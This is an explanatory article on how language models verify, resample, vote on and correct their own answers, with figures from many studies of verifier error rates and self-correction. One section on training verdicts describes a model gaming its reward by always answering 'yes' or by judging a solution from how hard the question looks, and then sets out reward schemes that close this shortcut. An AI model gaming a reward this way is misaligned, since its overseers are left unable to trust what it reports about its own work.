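False alarms do much less damage when the model replaces a rejected answer with a fresh attempt than when it revises the answer. A good model's fresh attempt is usually right, so rejecting a right answer mostly just means making another attempt. Suppose the stronger model from the revision example, with the same verifier, has a 95% chance of being right on every question. Retrying rejected answers raises its odds of being right from 19 to 1 to about 36 to 1, and its accuracy to 97.3%, whereas revision lowered its accuracy to 93.9%.

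But this gain depends heavily on the model having the same chance of a right answer on every question. Suppose instead that half the questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Average accuracy is still 50%. Resampling with the same verifier (10% false alarm rate, 30% miss rate) raises accuracy to 96% on the easy half and 25% on the hard half, for a mean of about 61%. The gain is then about 11 points instead of 25.

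The reason is that the verifier accepts most easy questions at once, so the later attempts go mainly to hard ones.

| Attempt | Share of all questions accepted | Of these, from the hard half | Accuracy of these answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 30% | 75% |
| Second | 18% | 63% | 51% |
| Third | 8% | 87% | 34% |
| Fourth | 5% | 96% | 28% |

By the fourth attempt, nearly three quarters of the accepted answers are wrong. An answer that passed after several rejections is less trustworthy than one that passed on the first attempt, even though the same verifier accepted both.

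This also affects how researchers predict the benefit of a verifier. Lu and colleagues define "verifier gain" as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the model's accuracy, and describe it as the limit of repeated resampling. If they calculated it from first attempts on the mixed questions, it would be 25 points, because 75% of the answers accepted at that stage are right. The true limit is 11 points, which is what Song and colleagues get by defining their gap question by question. Lu and colleagues' measure did track the real gains across 144 pairs of models, more closely with ten attempts than with three, so it is a good way to rank verifiers. But the correlation could be just as high if every predicted gain were too large.

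### The ceiling on resampling

More attempts cannot raise accuracy above the value given by the formula. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024; earlier titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*) uses this limit to compare weak and strong models. If 80% of the weak model's programs that pass the verifier are correct, and the strong model is correct 85% of the time on its first try, the weak model can never catch up by resampling, even with unlimited computation.

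The experiment used HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Each task's original tests served as the verifier, and a much larger set of tests was used to determine which programs worked. One task asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program that turned decimals into whole numbers still passed the original tests because they contained no decimals.

Weaker models had more of these false passes among their accepted programs, and several could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made. The formula predicts some of this even if the tests catch the same share of wrong programs from every model, because a weaker model submits more wrong programs for each right one. The models are now old, but the argument applies to any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers.

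According to the paper, Llama 3.1 8B had an 87% chance of success on 58% of the tasks and a 13% chance on the rest. The tests accepted every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A single unchecked attempt is correct 56% of the time, and resampling could raise this to at most 72%. Among accepted programs, accuracy falls from 84% at the first attempt to 58% at the second and 42% at the third.

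How long to keep trying depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, another attempt is worthwhile only if more than half of the programs accepted at that stage are right, so this system should stop after two. If a wrong program does ten times as much harm, more than 91% would have to be right, and the best choice is not to try at all. Stroebl and colleagues also ran the experiment directly on four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. When they assumed that a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models. False passes built up more slowly for the Code Llama models, so longer searches could be worthwhile when mistakes did little harm.

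If the verifier never accepts a wrong answer (m = 0), the ceiling disappears, and the formula gives 100% for any model that has some chance of success. A proof checker comes close to this for mathematics written in a formal language. A low success rate then only increases the number of attempts needed. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per attempt needs 1,000 attempts on average.

### The arithmetic of voting

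A majority vote uses no verifier, so its accuracy depends only on the attempts. Suppose that each of three attempts is right with probability p, and that wrong attempts always give the same wrong answer. The vote is right if all three attempts are right (p³) or exactly two are (3p²(1 − p)), which adds up to:

accuracy of three votes = 3p² − 2p³

A majority vote of three independent answers raises a 90% chance of being correct to 97.2% and lowers a 10% chance to 2.8%. On the mixed set of easy and hard questions, the gain on the easy half cancels the loss on the hard half, so the mean stays at 50%. More votes don't help, because they push the easy half closer to 100% and the hard half closer to zero. Resampling with the fallible verifier reached 61% on the same questions.

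*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that, in general, as votes are added, the accuracy of voting settles at the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common one. Voting can therefore help when wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on a question. If its wrong attempts always agree, voting over three attempts lowers its chance of being right to 35%. If they never agree, and ties are broken at random, three votes raise the chance to just under 50%, and with more votes it approaches 100%.

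Numerical problems often have many possible wrong answers, so mistakes can scatter, while multiple-choice questions have only a few. Even when many wrong answers are possible, a model can give the same one again and again across random samples. Tan, Sun and colleagues call this a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They found that inconsistent errors become much rarer as models grow, but self-consistent errors do not. Different models can also make the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

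Correlation between attempts is another way to describe the same problem. It is zero when one attempt's failure doesn't change the chance that the next will fail, and one when the attempts always succeed or fail together. Attempts at any single question are independent, but the correlation across the mixed set is 0.64 because a failure suggests that the question is hard.

Adding votes helps less when the votes are correlated. The vote share of n votes with correlation ρ varies as much as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. In an example from *Odds Law* (2026), a thousand voters with a correlation of just 0.1 are equivalent to about ten independent voters. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which studies models that predict stock movements, contains a formula for three correlated voters. If each is right 70% of the time, their vote is right 78.4% of the time when they are independent but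 only 70.8% when the correlation is 0.6.

This count of effective votes can mislead as a measure of accuracy. Suppose the chance of a right answer is 90% on half the questions and 60% on the other half. The attempts are correlated, so each extra vote adds less than an independent vote would. But each attempt is more likely to be right than wrong on every question, so a large enough vote will get them all right. *Odds Law* proves that the error that remains however many votes are added comes only from cases where the chance of a right vote is below one half.

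### Two verifiers with the same blind spots

Correlation also weakens a second verifier. If two verifiers each miss 30% of wrong answers, and their misses are independent, both miss the same answer 9% of the time. With correlation ρ, the joint miss rate is:

m² + ρ·m(1 − m)

At ρ = 0.6 this is 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.21, or 21.6%. The second verifier removes 28% of the misses instead of 70%.

The second verifier also adds false alarms if either one can reject an answer. The next table assumes that each verifier has a 10% false alarm rate, that the same correlation applies to false alarms, and that the system resamples until both accept. It also assumes that the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly.

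| | Joint miss rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 30% | 10% | 75% |
| Two, correlation 0.6 | 21.6% | 13.6% | 80% |
| Two, independent | 9% | 19% | 90% |

A strict rule like this suits resampling, where false alarms do little harm, but the opposite rule can be better for revising a strong model's answers. In the earlier example, a model with 95% accuracy got worse when it revised its answers using one verifier with a 50% miss rate and a 5% false alarm rate. Suppose the model instead revises only when two such verifiers both reject an answer. If the verifiers are independent, they almost never raise the same false alarm, and accuracy rises slightly to 95.5%. If they have a correlation of 0.6, accuracy falls to 94.5%, which is still a smaller loss than with one verifier.

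### Where real systems break the assumptions

The rates in the formulas depend on the questions, although the formulas treat them as fixed properties of a model or verifier. Reitich estimated correction and corruption rates on arithmetic problems of five difficulty levels, then used them to predict accuracy on new problems. When the new problems had the same mix of levels, predictions from the pooled rates were off by less than one point on average. When the new problems all came from one level, the average error was about seven points, compared with about four when he estimated the rates separately for each level. A company that measures a check on typical questions could therefore be quite wrong about its effect on the hardest ones.

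The rates also change as models improve. Song and colleagues found that, for a given verifier, the gap shrinks as the generator gets stronger, because the remaining mistakes are harder to detect. They may also be harder to repair. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), 62% of the errors by GPT-3.5, the weaker model, were calculation errors, against 22% for DeepSeek, which more often set up the problem wrongly. GPT-3.5 had corrected 68% of its errors after three rounds of review, while DeepSeek reached 20% after the first round and did not improve further. With only a few models compared, this is weak evidence for a general rule. If the rule does hold, the break-even analysis above overestimates how much checking helps strong models. Raising the miss rate from 50% to 70% and cutting the repair chance from 50% to 30% would lower the break-even accuracy from 91% to 78%.

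A verifier's miss rate depends on where the wrong answers come from. Lu and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy were more likely to pass wrong answers when the answers came from themselves or from models of the same family. In the basketball experiment, resampling could raise GPT 5.4's accuracy from 50% to 87% if it caught its own wrong scores as often as the altered ones the researchers supplied, assuming that all the games were equally hard. It would probably catch fewer of its own, because it already finds them plausible. Davidson and colleagues found that models retrained on a changed fact gave the new answer when asked, but still accepted the old one as correct. A verifier with this fault would pass answers that are out of date.

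The chance of spoiling a right answer depends on what else the model sees during the revision. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 of its own working programs, and it broke 28. When he added material from another model to the same request, it broke 100. The programs, instructions and tests were identical, so the rate measured without the extra material would have underestimated the rate with it by a factor of more than three.

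Some apparent repairs have nothing to do with reasoning. A program usually has to extract the final answer from the model's text to mark it, and *The Calibration Floor* (2026) points out that this can fail at different rates before and after revision. If the first response runs out of tokens before giving its answer, it counts as wrong. A shorter revision that reaches the same conclusion then counts as a repair. A longer revision can have the opposite effect. In Zhang's test of Phi-4-reasoning-plus on 1,319 maths problems, 650 of the original lines of reasoning and 546 of the revised ones hit the token limit.

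Searching through more candidates can make a verifier less reliable. The resampling formula assumes that the system takes the first acceptable answer, but best-of-N takes the highest-scoring one, so it favours wrong answers that the verifier overrates. Suppose one attempt in 100 contains a mistake that always earns the top score. The chance that at least one attempt contains it is about 10% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar danger in beam search, which scores partial solutions and continues only the best ones. If the verifier overrates a faulty early step, all the surviving solutions may contain it. The paper's method makes higher-scoring steps more likely to be chosen instead of always taking the top one, then puts the finished answers to a vote. This keeps some lower-ranked solutions in case the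 verifier is wrong.

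## Do models catch their own mistakes when they think for longer?

In early 2023, Madaan and colleagues proposed Self-Refine, which aims to improve a model's answers through a loop in which the model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, without extra training or outside help. Later that year, Huang and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models often did worse on reasoning questions after reviewing their own work. That paper is the source of the result in the previous section, where GPT-4 lost eight right answers out of 191.

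Some of the earlier gains depended on the experimenters knowing the right answer and asking for a revision only when the model was wrong. Users can't do the same, since they would have no reason to ask if they already knew the answer. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) write in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* that task-specific hints in prompts can also inflate the gains. In 2024, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati reported that models also struggled to verify their own work on reasoning and planning tasks. A simple program could have checked many of the plans, as with the Sudoku puzzles in the previous section.

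Samanta and colleagues reran Self-Refine on newer models, with up to ten rounds on each of 540 questions in maths, science and common sense. Llama 70B went from 336 right answers to 337, and Qwen 32B stayed at 336. But OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open model from the newer generation of reasoning models, went from 338 to 445.

The method improved gpt-oss's answers much more than those of the other two models, which didn't benefit at all. Some of this improvement probably comes from gpt-oss thinking the problem through properly for the first time, since the researchers had turned off its hidden reasoning while it wrote its first answers. Those answers took only about 530 tokens each, while verification alone took about 10,000 tokens per question in a similar checking procedure. Looking at the checks a model makes within a normal line of reasoning is a better way to find out how much reasoning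 models gain from checking.

### Better first answers

In reinforcement learning, a model works on problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens the reasoning that leads to correct ones. Models trained this way write much longer chains of thought, with frequent remarks such as "wait" and "let me check". They may be more accurate because they catch more of their own mistakes.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied two models before and after reinforcement learning. They compared the accuracy of the first answer each model reached in its reasoning with the accuracy of its final answer. Training raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points in a model with 7 billion parameters and by 4.6 points in one with 32 billion. The accuracy gained by continuing to reason after the first answer grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively.

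The main study, by Kang and colleagues, covered eight reasoning models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of maths problems. Each model produced 3,427 lines of reasoning. A separate language model marked every line that contained a possible final answer, and human reviewers agreed with 94% of a sample of these marks. The researchers counted the text between two successive answers as one "reflection". More than 90% of reflections left the answer as it was, whether right or wrong, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

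These figures leave out corrections a model makes before its first answer. If a model makes a mistake in its third step and corrects it in the fifth, before reaching an answer, the study counts this as a successful first try. Reinforcement learning could have made models much better at this kind of correction without changing what happens after the first answer.

The share of reflections that change an answer also understates their value, because most first answers are right and need no correction. Kang and colleagues measured this value more directly by stopping one model, Qwen3-8B, as soon as it reached an answer. The last column of this table is calculated from their results.

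| Problem set | Accuracy with full reasoning | Accuracy when stopped at first answer | Tokens saved | Increase in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 70.8% | 65.0% | 23% | 20% |
| Olympiad Bench | 80.2% | 76.9% | 28% | 17% |
| AIME 2024 | 82.1% | 77.9% | 29% | 23% |
| AMC | 93.0% | 90.0% | 37% | 43% |
| Math500 | 97.4% | 94.4% | 49% | 115% |

On Math500, the easiest set, half of the tokens came after the first answer. Dropping them lowered accuracy by only three percentage points, but this more than doubled the number of wrong answers, from 26 to 56 per thousand. That error rate might be acceptable for exam practice, but probably not for invoicing.

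On hard problems, the models reached their first answer later than on easy ones and re-checked it less. So a long stretch of re-checking is not a sign that the problem was hard for the model.

### Suppressing the re-checks

Stopping at the first answer also removes other useful thinking, such as trying a different method. To separate this from checking, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, had GPT-5 label each step in four models' reasoning as ordinary work, a "rethink" (a change of approach) or a "recheck" (a test of an earlier result). Rethinks and rechecks together made up about a third of the steps, and often more. In Qwen3-8B's reasoning, rechecks were 40–58% of this combined group, and about 85–95% of them only confirmed the earlier result.

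The researchers then tried to stop the rechecks. A small classifier detected each recheck as it began, and the system inserted a sentence telling the model that the result needed no further checking and that it should move on. The wording mattered because a bare "No need to check" could set off a loop in which the model kept restarting the check.

In a second version, the system compared each recheck with the 30 most similar ones from a collection of 10,000 earlier rechecks. It stopped the recheck only if more than 80% of those 30 had changed nothing.

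| Model | No intervention | All rechecks suppressed | Unpromising rechecks suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 79.6% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7% | 64.2% | 65.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 81.2% | 83.5% |

Suppressing every recheck shortened the reasoning by 11–13% and lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points. For Qwen3-8B, the loss was less than half of what Kang and colleagues found when they stopped the same model at its first answer, which suggests that much of the benefit of continuing past that answer comes from rethinking. Selective suppression still shortened the reasoning by 8–9%, with little effect on accuracy. Two of the models improved slightly, but the gain was about a dozen right answers in some 2,300 runs, which could easily be chance.

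The proportion of useful rechecks is uncertain. In the collection of earlier rechecks, GPT-5 labelled about 30% as necessary, at least twice the share in the main analysis. That collection came from different problems, and the researchers had dropped the unclear cases. If the higher figure is more accurate, models waste less effort on checking than the main analysis suggests.

A model's uncertainty can also indicate when a second attempt is worthwhile. In *Reinforcement Inference*, Sun (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on 12,032 multiple-choice questions with ten options each and recorded the probability it assigned to each option. When its top choice had a probability below 60%, or the probabilities were too spread out, the system showed the model its first response and asked it to start again from first principles. The prompt told the model that it had seemed unsure, but not that it was wrong.

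Accuracy rose from 60.7% to 84.0% when 61% of the questions got a second pass. Giving every question a second pass resulted in 84.4% accuracy, so selecting questions by the probabilities caught nearly all those on which a second pass helped. The warning alone, without a real first attempt, led to lower accuracy than the ordinary prompt.

This gain is far larger than anything in the studies of reasoning traces, but the model was told to discard its first answer, so the second pass was more a new attempt than a check. The baseline was a single pass in which the model always chose its most probable next token. Two independent attempts with the same careful instructions would have been a better comparison.

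### The same error in someone else's words

A model that fails to correct a mistake may lack the knowledge to see it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) distinguishes these cases by testing whether a model corrects the same error in the user's message and in its own reply. For example, in one version of the test, the user asks what 1 + 1 makes and claims that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the experimenter inserts "The answer is 3" as the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues.

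Tsui defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message and 20% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. The blind spot is zero if the model recovers equally often in both cases, and negative if it recovers more often from its own errors.

The test used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school maths problems with an inserted mistake, and 448 harder problems with mistakes from real model output. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Llama-3.1-8B had a blind spot of 97% on the school maths problems, so it almost never recovered from a mistake in its own reply, even though it could correct many of the same mistakes for a user.

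Reasoning models generally had little or no blind spot for their own errors, though smaller ones were less consistent. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter reasoning version of Llama recovered from 92% of the school maths errors in its own reply and 89% of those in the user's message. The Llama model it was built from had a 69% blind spot on the same problems. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning version had a 49% blind spot on the trivial questions.

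Tsui traces the difference to training data. The typical example in ordinary instruction data contains no phrases such as "wait" or "hold on", because people prefer to read polished answers. The typical example contains 30 of them in one large collection of reasoning data and 170 in another. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B recovered from only 4.5% of its own errors, but this rose to 79% when the experimenter added "Wait" after the mistake. With reasoning on, it recovered from 89%.

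This is strong evidence that reasoning models can reverse course within a line of reasoning, which the study of first answers could not measure. It does not show that adding "Wait" makes answers more reliable overall, because every test item contains an error and the test therefore cannot measure how often the word would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

The inserted errors are also easier to catch than the ones models make themselves. When Tsui collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. The ones they caught were mistakes they could have corrected in their own work but didn't. They may have missed the rest because they didn't know better, or because the mistakes looked just as convincing coming from a user.

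### Finding the faulty step

A model that has identified its answer as wrong still has to find the mistake. If it finds the first faulty step, it can keep everything before that step and redo the rest. If it picks a later step, the mistake stays in the part it keeps.

Samanta and colleagues describe such a case. Qwen 32B had to find the distance between two parallel lines in space. It chose the wrong method in its third step, applied it from the fourth step on, and got a wrong answer. When told the answer was wrong, it identified the fourth step as the mistake, redid the work from there with the same method, and got another wrong answer. On the next try, it identified the third step as the mistake, chose a different formula, and got the correct distance, 7.

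Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, explain why checking a solution can easily miss an early mistake. The usual check goes through the solution in order and tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones. A bad choice of method can pass this test because nothing before it rules it out, and the error shows only when later steps produce something impossible. Wang and colleagues prove that a checker that uses only this test cannot always find the earliest point where a problem can be detected. Their method also tests whether each step can support the next one. Where the two tests disagree, it splits the steps into smaller pieces and rechecks them, then compares the possible sources of the error.

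To make faulty steps easier to find, Samanta and colleagues had eight models, with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters, write one step per paragraph. When a final answer was wrong, the system told the model so and asked for the number of the first faulty step. For comparison, the model saw the same solution as continuous text and had to quote the passage where the error began. The part of the solution kept after this check contained only sound steps in 36% to 90% of attempts with numbered steps, depending on the model, and in 17% to 67% with continuous text. When the kept part was sound, the models reached the right answer 2.7 times as often as when an error remained.

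Much of the advantage of numbering comes from fewer failed attempts, though. With continuous text, 27% of attempts failed to give a usable location, often because the quotation didn't match the solution, compared with under 1% with step numbers. When both methods gave a usable location, models with at least 14 billion parameters placed the error too late in 25% of cases with numbers and 30% without. So numbering seems to help larger models find errors, but by less than the overall results suggest. The reference answers came from three Claude models, which agreed unanimously on only 68% of solutions.

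The models gained 15 to 31 points of accuracy when they had numbered steps and were repeatedly told they were wrong. This doesn't mean they could do the same alone, because a model that is told each time that its answer to a multiple-choice question is wrong can try the options in turn.

### Separate questions or one re-reading

When no one tells the model that it is wrong, it has to judge its answer for itself. In the simplest version, it rereads the whole solution and decides whether it is correct. Chain-of-Verification, a 2024 method by Dhuliawala and colleagues, splits this check into smaller ones. The model writes questions about the facts and calculations its answer depends on, answers each one separately, and then compares the results with the original answer. The method was designed to reduce invented facts in tasks such as writing lists.

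In the hall example from the first section, the model wrote 312 for 14 times 23. One of the questions would be "What is 14 times 23?", and the model would answer it without seeing the 312, so it could not just agree with its earlier answer.

Samanta and colleagues tried both kinds of check on the first answers of all eight models. With separate questions, the models flagged 59% of wrong answers, up from 55%, and still accepted 89% of right answers. The table restates the results as miss rates and false alarm rates.

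| Model | Misses, re-reading | Misses, separate questions | False alarms, re-reading | False alarms, separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 23% | 46% | 57% | 24% |
| Llama 8B | 41% | 24% | 23% | 32% |
| Llama 70B | 58% | 57% | 9% | 7% |
| Qwen 7B | 85% | 65% | 5% | 10% |
| Qwen 14B | 79% | 48% | 3% | 10% |
| Qwen 32B | 57% | 54% | 5% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15% | 21% | 11% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12% | 15% | 8% | 4% |
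| All | 45% | 41% | 11% | 11% |

The overall improvement was small, but individual error rates changed a lot. For most models, separate questions reduced one kind of error, either rejecting right answers or accepting wrong ones, and increased the other. The smallest Llama model had rejected more than half of its right answers when it re-read them, and with separate questions it rejected answers much less often. Qwen 14B had accepted nearly every answer, and it began to reject more. Only Llama 70B improved on both measures, and only slightly.

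Separate questions improved final answers more than re-reading did on six of the eight models, but the difference was clear on only two, Llama 70B and Qwen 32B, at about three points. For gpt-oss-20b, re-reading was better by nearly four points. Separate questions seem most useful for a model that tends to approve its own work, and a model that already finds most of its mistakes may do worse with them.

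The models became more likely to reject right answers in later rounds, partly because the answers they readily accept leave the loop early, so the right answers that remain are ones they have already doubted. Over the whole procedure with re-reading, the models corrected 10.8% of their wrong answers and changed 3.9% of their right ones to wrong ones. By the break-even formula in the previous section, a model with these rates would become more accurate only if its accuracy started below about 73%.

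### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

Thinking for longer can also make a model miss a question it would have answered correctly right away. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to elicit this failure. In one, the model reads that it has, for example, an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant probabilities, and must say how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning. As its reasoning got longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%, or to about 80% when the distraction was computer code. In its reasoning, the model considered the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant details.

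OpenAI's o3 was better at ignoring distractions but had trouble with familiar-looking questions. One question mentions the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, as in a well-known puzzle, but asks only how many rooms there are. When o3 recognised the puzzle, it tended to apply its complicated solution. It did better when the researchers added distractions, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognise.

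In a third task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study had by far the strongest relationship with real grades. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions got worse because it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predicted much less. Showing the model a few students with their actual grades largely corrected this.

The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. The first was to ask for a particular amount of thinking. The second was to let the model decide how long to think, draw five responses to each question and compare the shorter with the longer. Accuracy often fell more steeply with the second method. DeepSeek R1 dropped from 70% to 30% on the counting task with five distractions, and all the models did worse on logic puzzles when their reasoning ran longer.

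But long responses may result from confusion rather than cause it. A model that misreads a clue early on will run into contradictions and keep going, so its longest attempts will tend to be its worst even if the extra thinking does no harm. The longest attempts at the logic puzzles contained a lot of second-guessing, which fits either explanation. Tests that set the amount of thinking in advance are better evidence of whether extra thinking causes mistakes, and their results on the puzzles were more mixed.

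Longer reasoning did no damage on ordinary arithmetic tests, so the harm seems to be limited to particular kinds of question. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of easy questions, includes results for newer models. Kelly and colleagues ran 21 models on it at several effort levels in late 2026, and more effort usually helped, sometimes a great deal. The extra thinking didn't help Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which scored about one point higher at low effort than at xhigh, a difference too small to be meaningful.

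However, one of the older problems remains. In about 8% of the wrong answers on the exam, the model overlooked a changed detail and either solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise.

### Right once and right every time

Most people can answer each of the exam's 544 questions in about a minute, but at least one earlier model had failed each of them. The five best models of late 2026 got between 96% and 98% right on a single try. When they had to succeed on all sixteen tries at a group of four similar questions, their average fell to 86%, and the best score was GPT-6.2 Astra's 92%.

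If failures were spread randomly across questions, the drop would be much larger. A model that is right 97.8% of the time, as GPT-6.2 Astra was, would be right on all sixteen independent tries only 70% of the time. Its actual score is higher because its failures cluster on a few questions. Across all 18 models in the main comparison, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions it got wrong on only some runs. Asking a question again works well only for exposing failures that vary from run to run.

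More effort made models more consistent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every question in 35% of groups at low effort and 68% at max, and GPT-6.2 Astra gained 18 to 20 points on this measure from low to xhigh. Almost every model could already solve at least one question in each group at low effort, so that measure had little room to improve. A little thinking often brought most of the benefit. Gemini 3.6 Flash passed 8% of groups with thinking off and 45% at high effort, and low effort achieved more than three-quarters of that gain.

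The benefit depended on the kind of question. These are the shares of groups that Gemini 4 Carbon passed:

| Type of question | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Maths and step-by-step procedures | 55.1% | 97.5% |
| Vision | 66.8% | 69.9% |

Extra thinking almost eliminated the failures in maths but barely affected those in vision. About 73% of all wrong answers involved a visual mistake, such as miscounting objects or following an arrow to the wrong place. Partly hidden objects were a common problem, and many wrong counts were off by only one. A model that has misread a picture probably goes on reasoning from the misreading. Checking the later steps cannot correct this, because the model would have to look at the picture again and see something different.

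Some of the other mistakes should be easy to catch. In 42 of the 132 cases where models made a mistake in a simple text procedure, they had worked out the right result and then written down a different one. Most of these slips came from the smallest models. Comparing the last line of reasoning with the final answer would be enough to find them and would take very few tokens.

A reliable model would at least express doubt when it was likely to be wrong. Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases where they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues did not count how often the models hedged when they were right. If Claude hedges just as often on right answers, users can't use its hedging to identify wrong ones.

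### Guessing when the answer is missing

Thinking for longer is least likely to help when a question depends on a fact the model never learned. AA-Omniscience, the factual recall test introduced in the first section, measures how models respond to such questions. When Jackson and colleagues launched it in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

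Newer models know more, but extra effort adds little to what they can recall. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 66% accuracy with xhigh effort and 67% with max. On the test's overall score, which penalizes wrong answers, GPT-6 Astra got 44 at high effort and 43 at xhigh. These one-point differences are too small to show that more thinking helps or harms. The comparisons cover only the top settings, so a larger effect might appear between low and high.

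Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly at max effort and scored 43 overall. If the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model answered about 24% of the questions wrongly. It therefore gave wrong answers to roughly seven in ten of the questions it didn't get right, even with as much thinking as the setting allows.

MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model without reasoning, has the lowest hallucination rate on the list. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to only 1%. A user who wants facts would still prefer a model that knows more, but the result shows that a model can refrain from guessing without long reasoning. Scores from different dates should be compared with care, because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' overall scores.

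## Can a model be trained to check its own work?

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching the right answer, whether or not it can recognise a wrong one. Since 2025, several research groups have also given the model a solution to judge, often one of its own, and rewarded it for judging correctly.

### Rewarding the verdict

The simplest training method uses problems with known answers, such as the one in the first section about a hall that seats 313 people. The model answers the question several times, and a program compares each answer with 313. The model then sees the question again with one of its own solutions and has to say whether the solution is correct. If the solution ends in 303, the model gets a reward only for saying "no". The program can grade these verdicts against the known answer too, so nobody has to do it by hand.

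A model can earn much of this reward without checking anything. If 90% of its solutions are right, it can output "yes" every time and be correct 90% of the time. Always answering "yes" earns more reward as the model improves during training, because fewer of its solutions are wrong.

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) deal with this by putting equal numbers of right and wrong solutions in every training batch. A model that always says "yes" then earns only half the reward. A model could still earn more than half by accepting solutions to questions that look easy and rejecting solutions to questions that look hard.

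Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, use a reward that also removes this shortcut. If the model has written G solutions to a question, c of them right and w wrong, then a correct verdict earns:

passing a right solution: 2w/G

rejecting a wrong solution: 2c/G

Suppose six of eight solutions are right, and a model earns 0.5 for passing a right one and 1.5 for rejecting a wrong one. Always saying "yes" earns 3 in total, as does always saying "no", while judging every solution correctly earns 6. Whatever the mix, giving every solution the same verdict earns half of what perfect judgement earns, so guessing from the difficulty of the question doesn't help.

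### Training on verdicts alone

Chen and colleagues tested whether training a model to solve problems also teaches it to check its solutions, and vice versa. They trained two copies of each of three Qwen2.5 models for 1,000 steps on the same maths problems. They rewarded one copy only for correct answers, and the other only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. The table shows averages over six sets of test problems.

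| Model size | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to check | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The copies trained only to check solved about as many problems as the others and used fewer tokens, about a quarter as many in the largest model. Chen and colleagues think these models learned to check when a mistake was likely instead of going back over sound steps.

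The comparison is less impressive for the smallest model, because training it to solve problems had helped little. With a majority vote over its answers, that training raised scores by only one to two points on three problem sets and lowered them by three on a fourth. The 7-billion-parameter results also vary a lot between problem sets. The copy trained to check scored about four points higher on Math500 and about six points lower on AIME 2025.

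In the other direction, training the smallest model to solve did not make it better at judging its own solutions. The researchers also had every model judge solutions written by another model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. These are the shares of correct verdicts:

| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
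| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The results for the two smaller models fit the paper's claim that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to check answers. The largest model's results do not fit, because it gained 4.4 points from training on solutions, nearly as much as the 5.0 it gained from training on verdicts. The asymmetry may be limited to small models.

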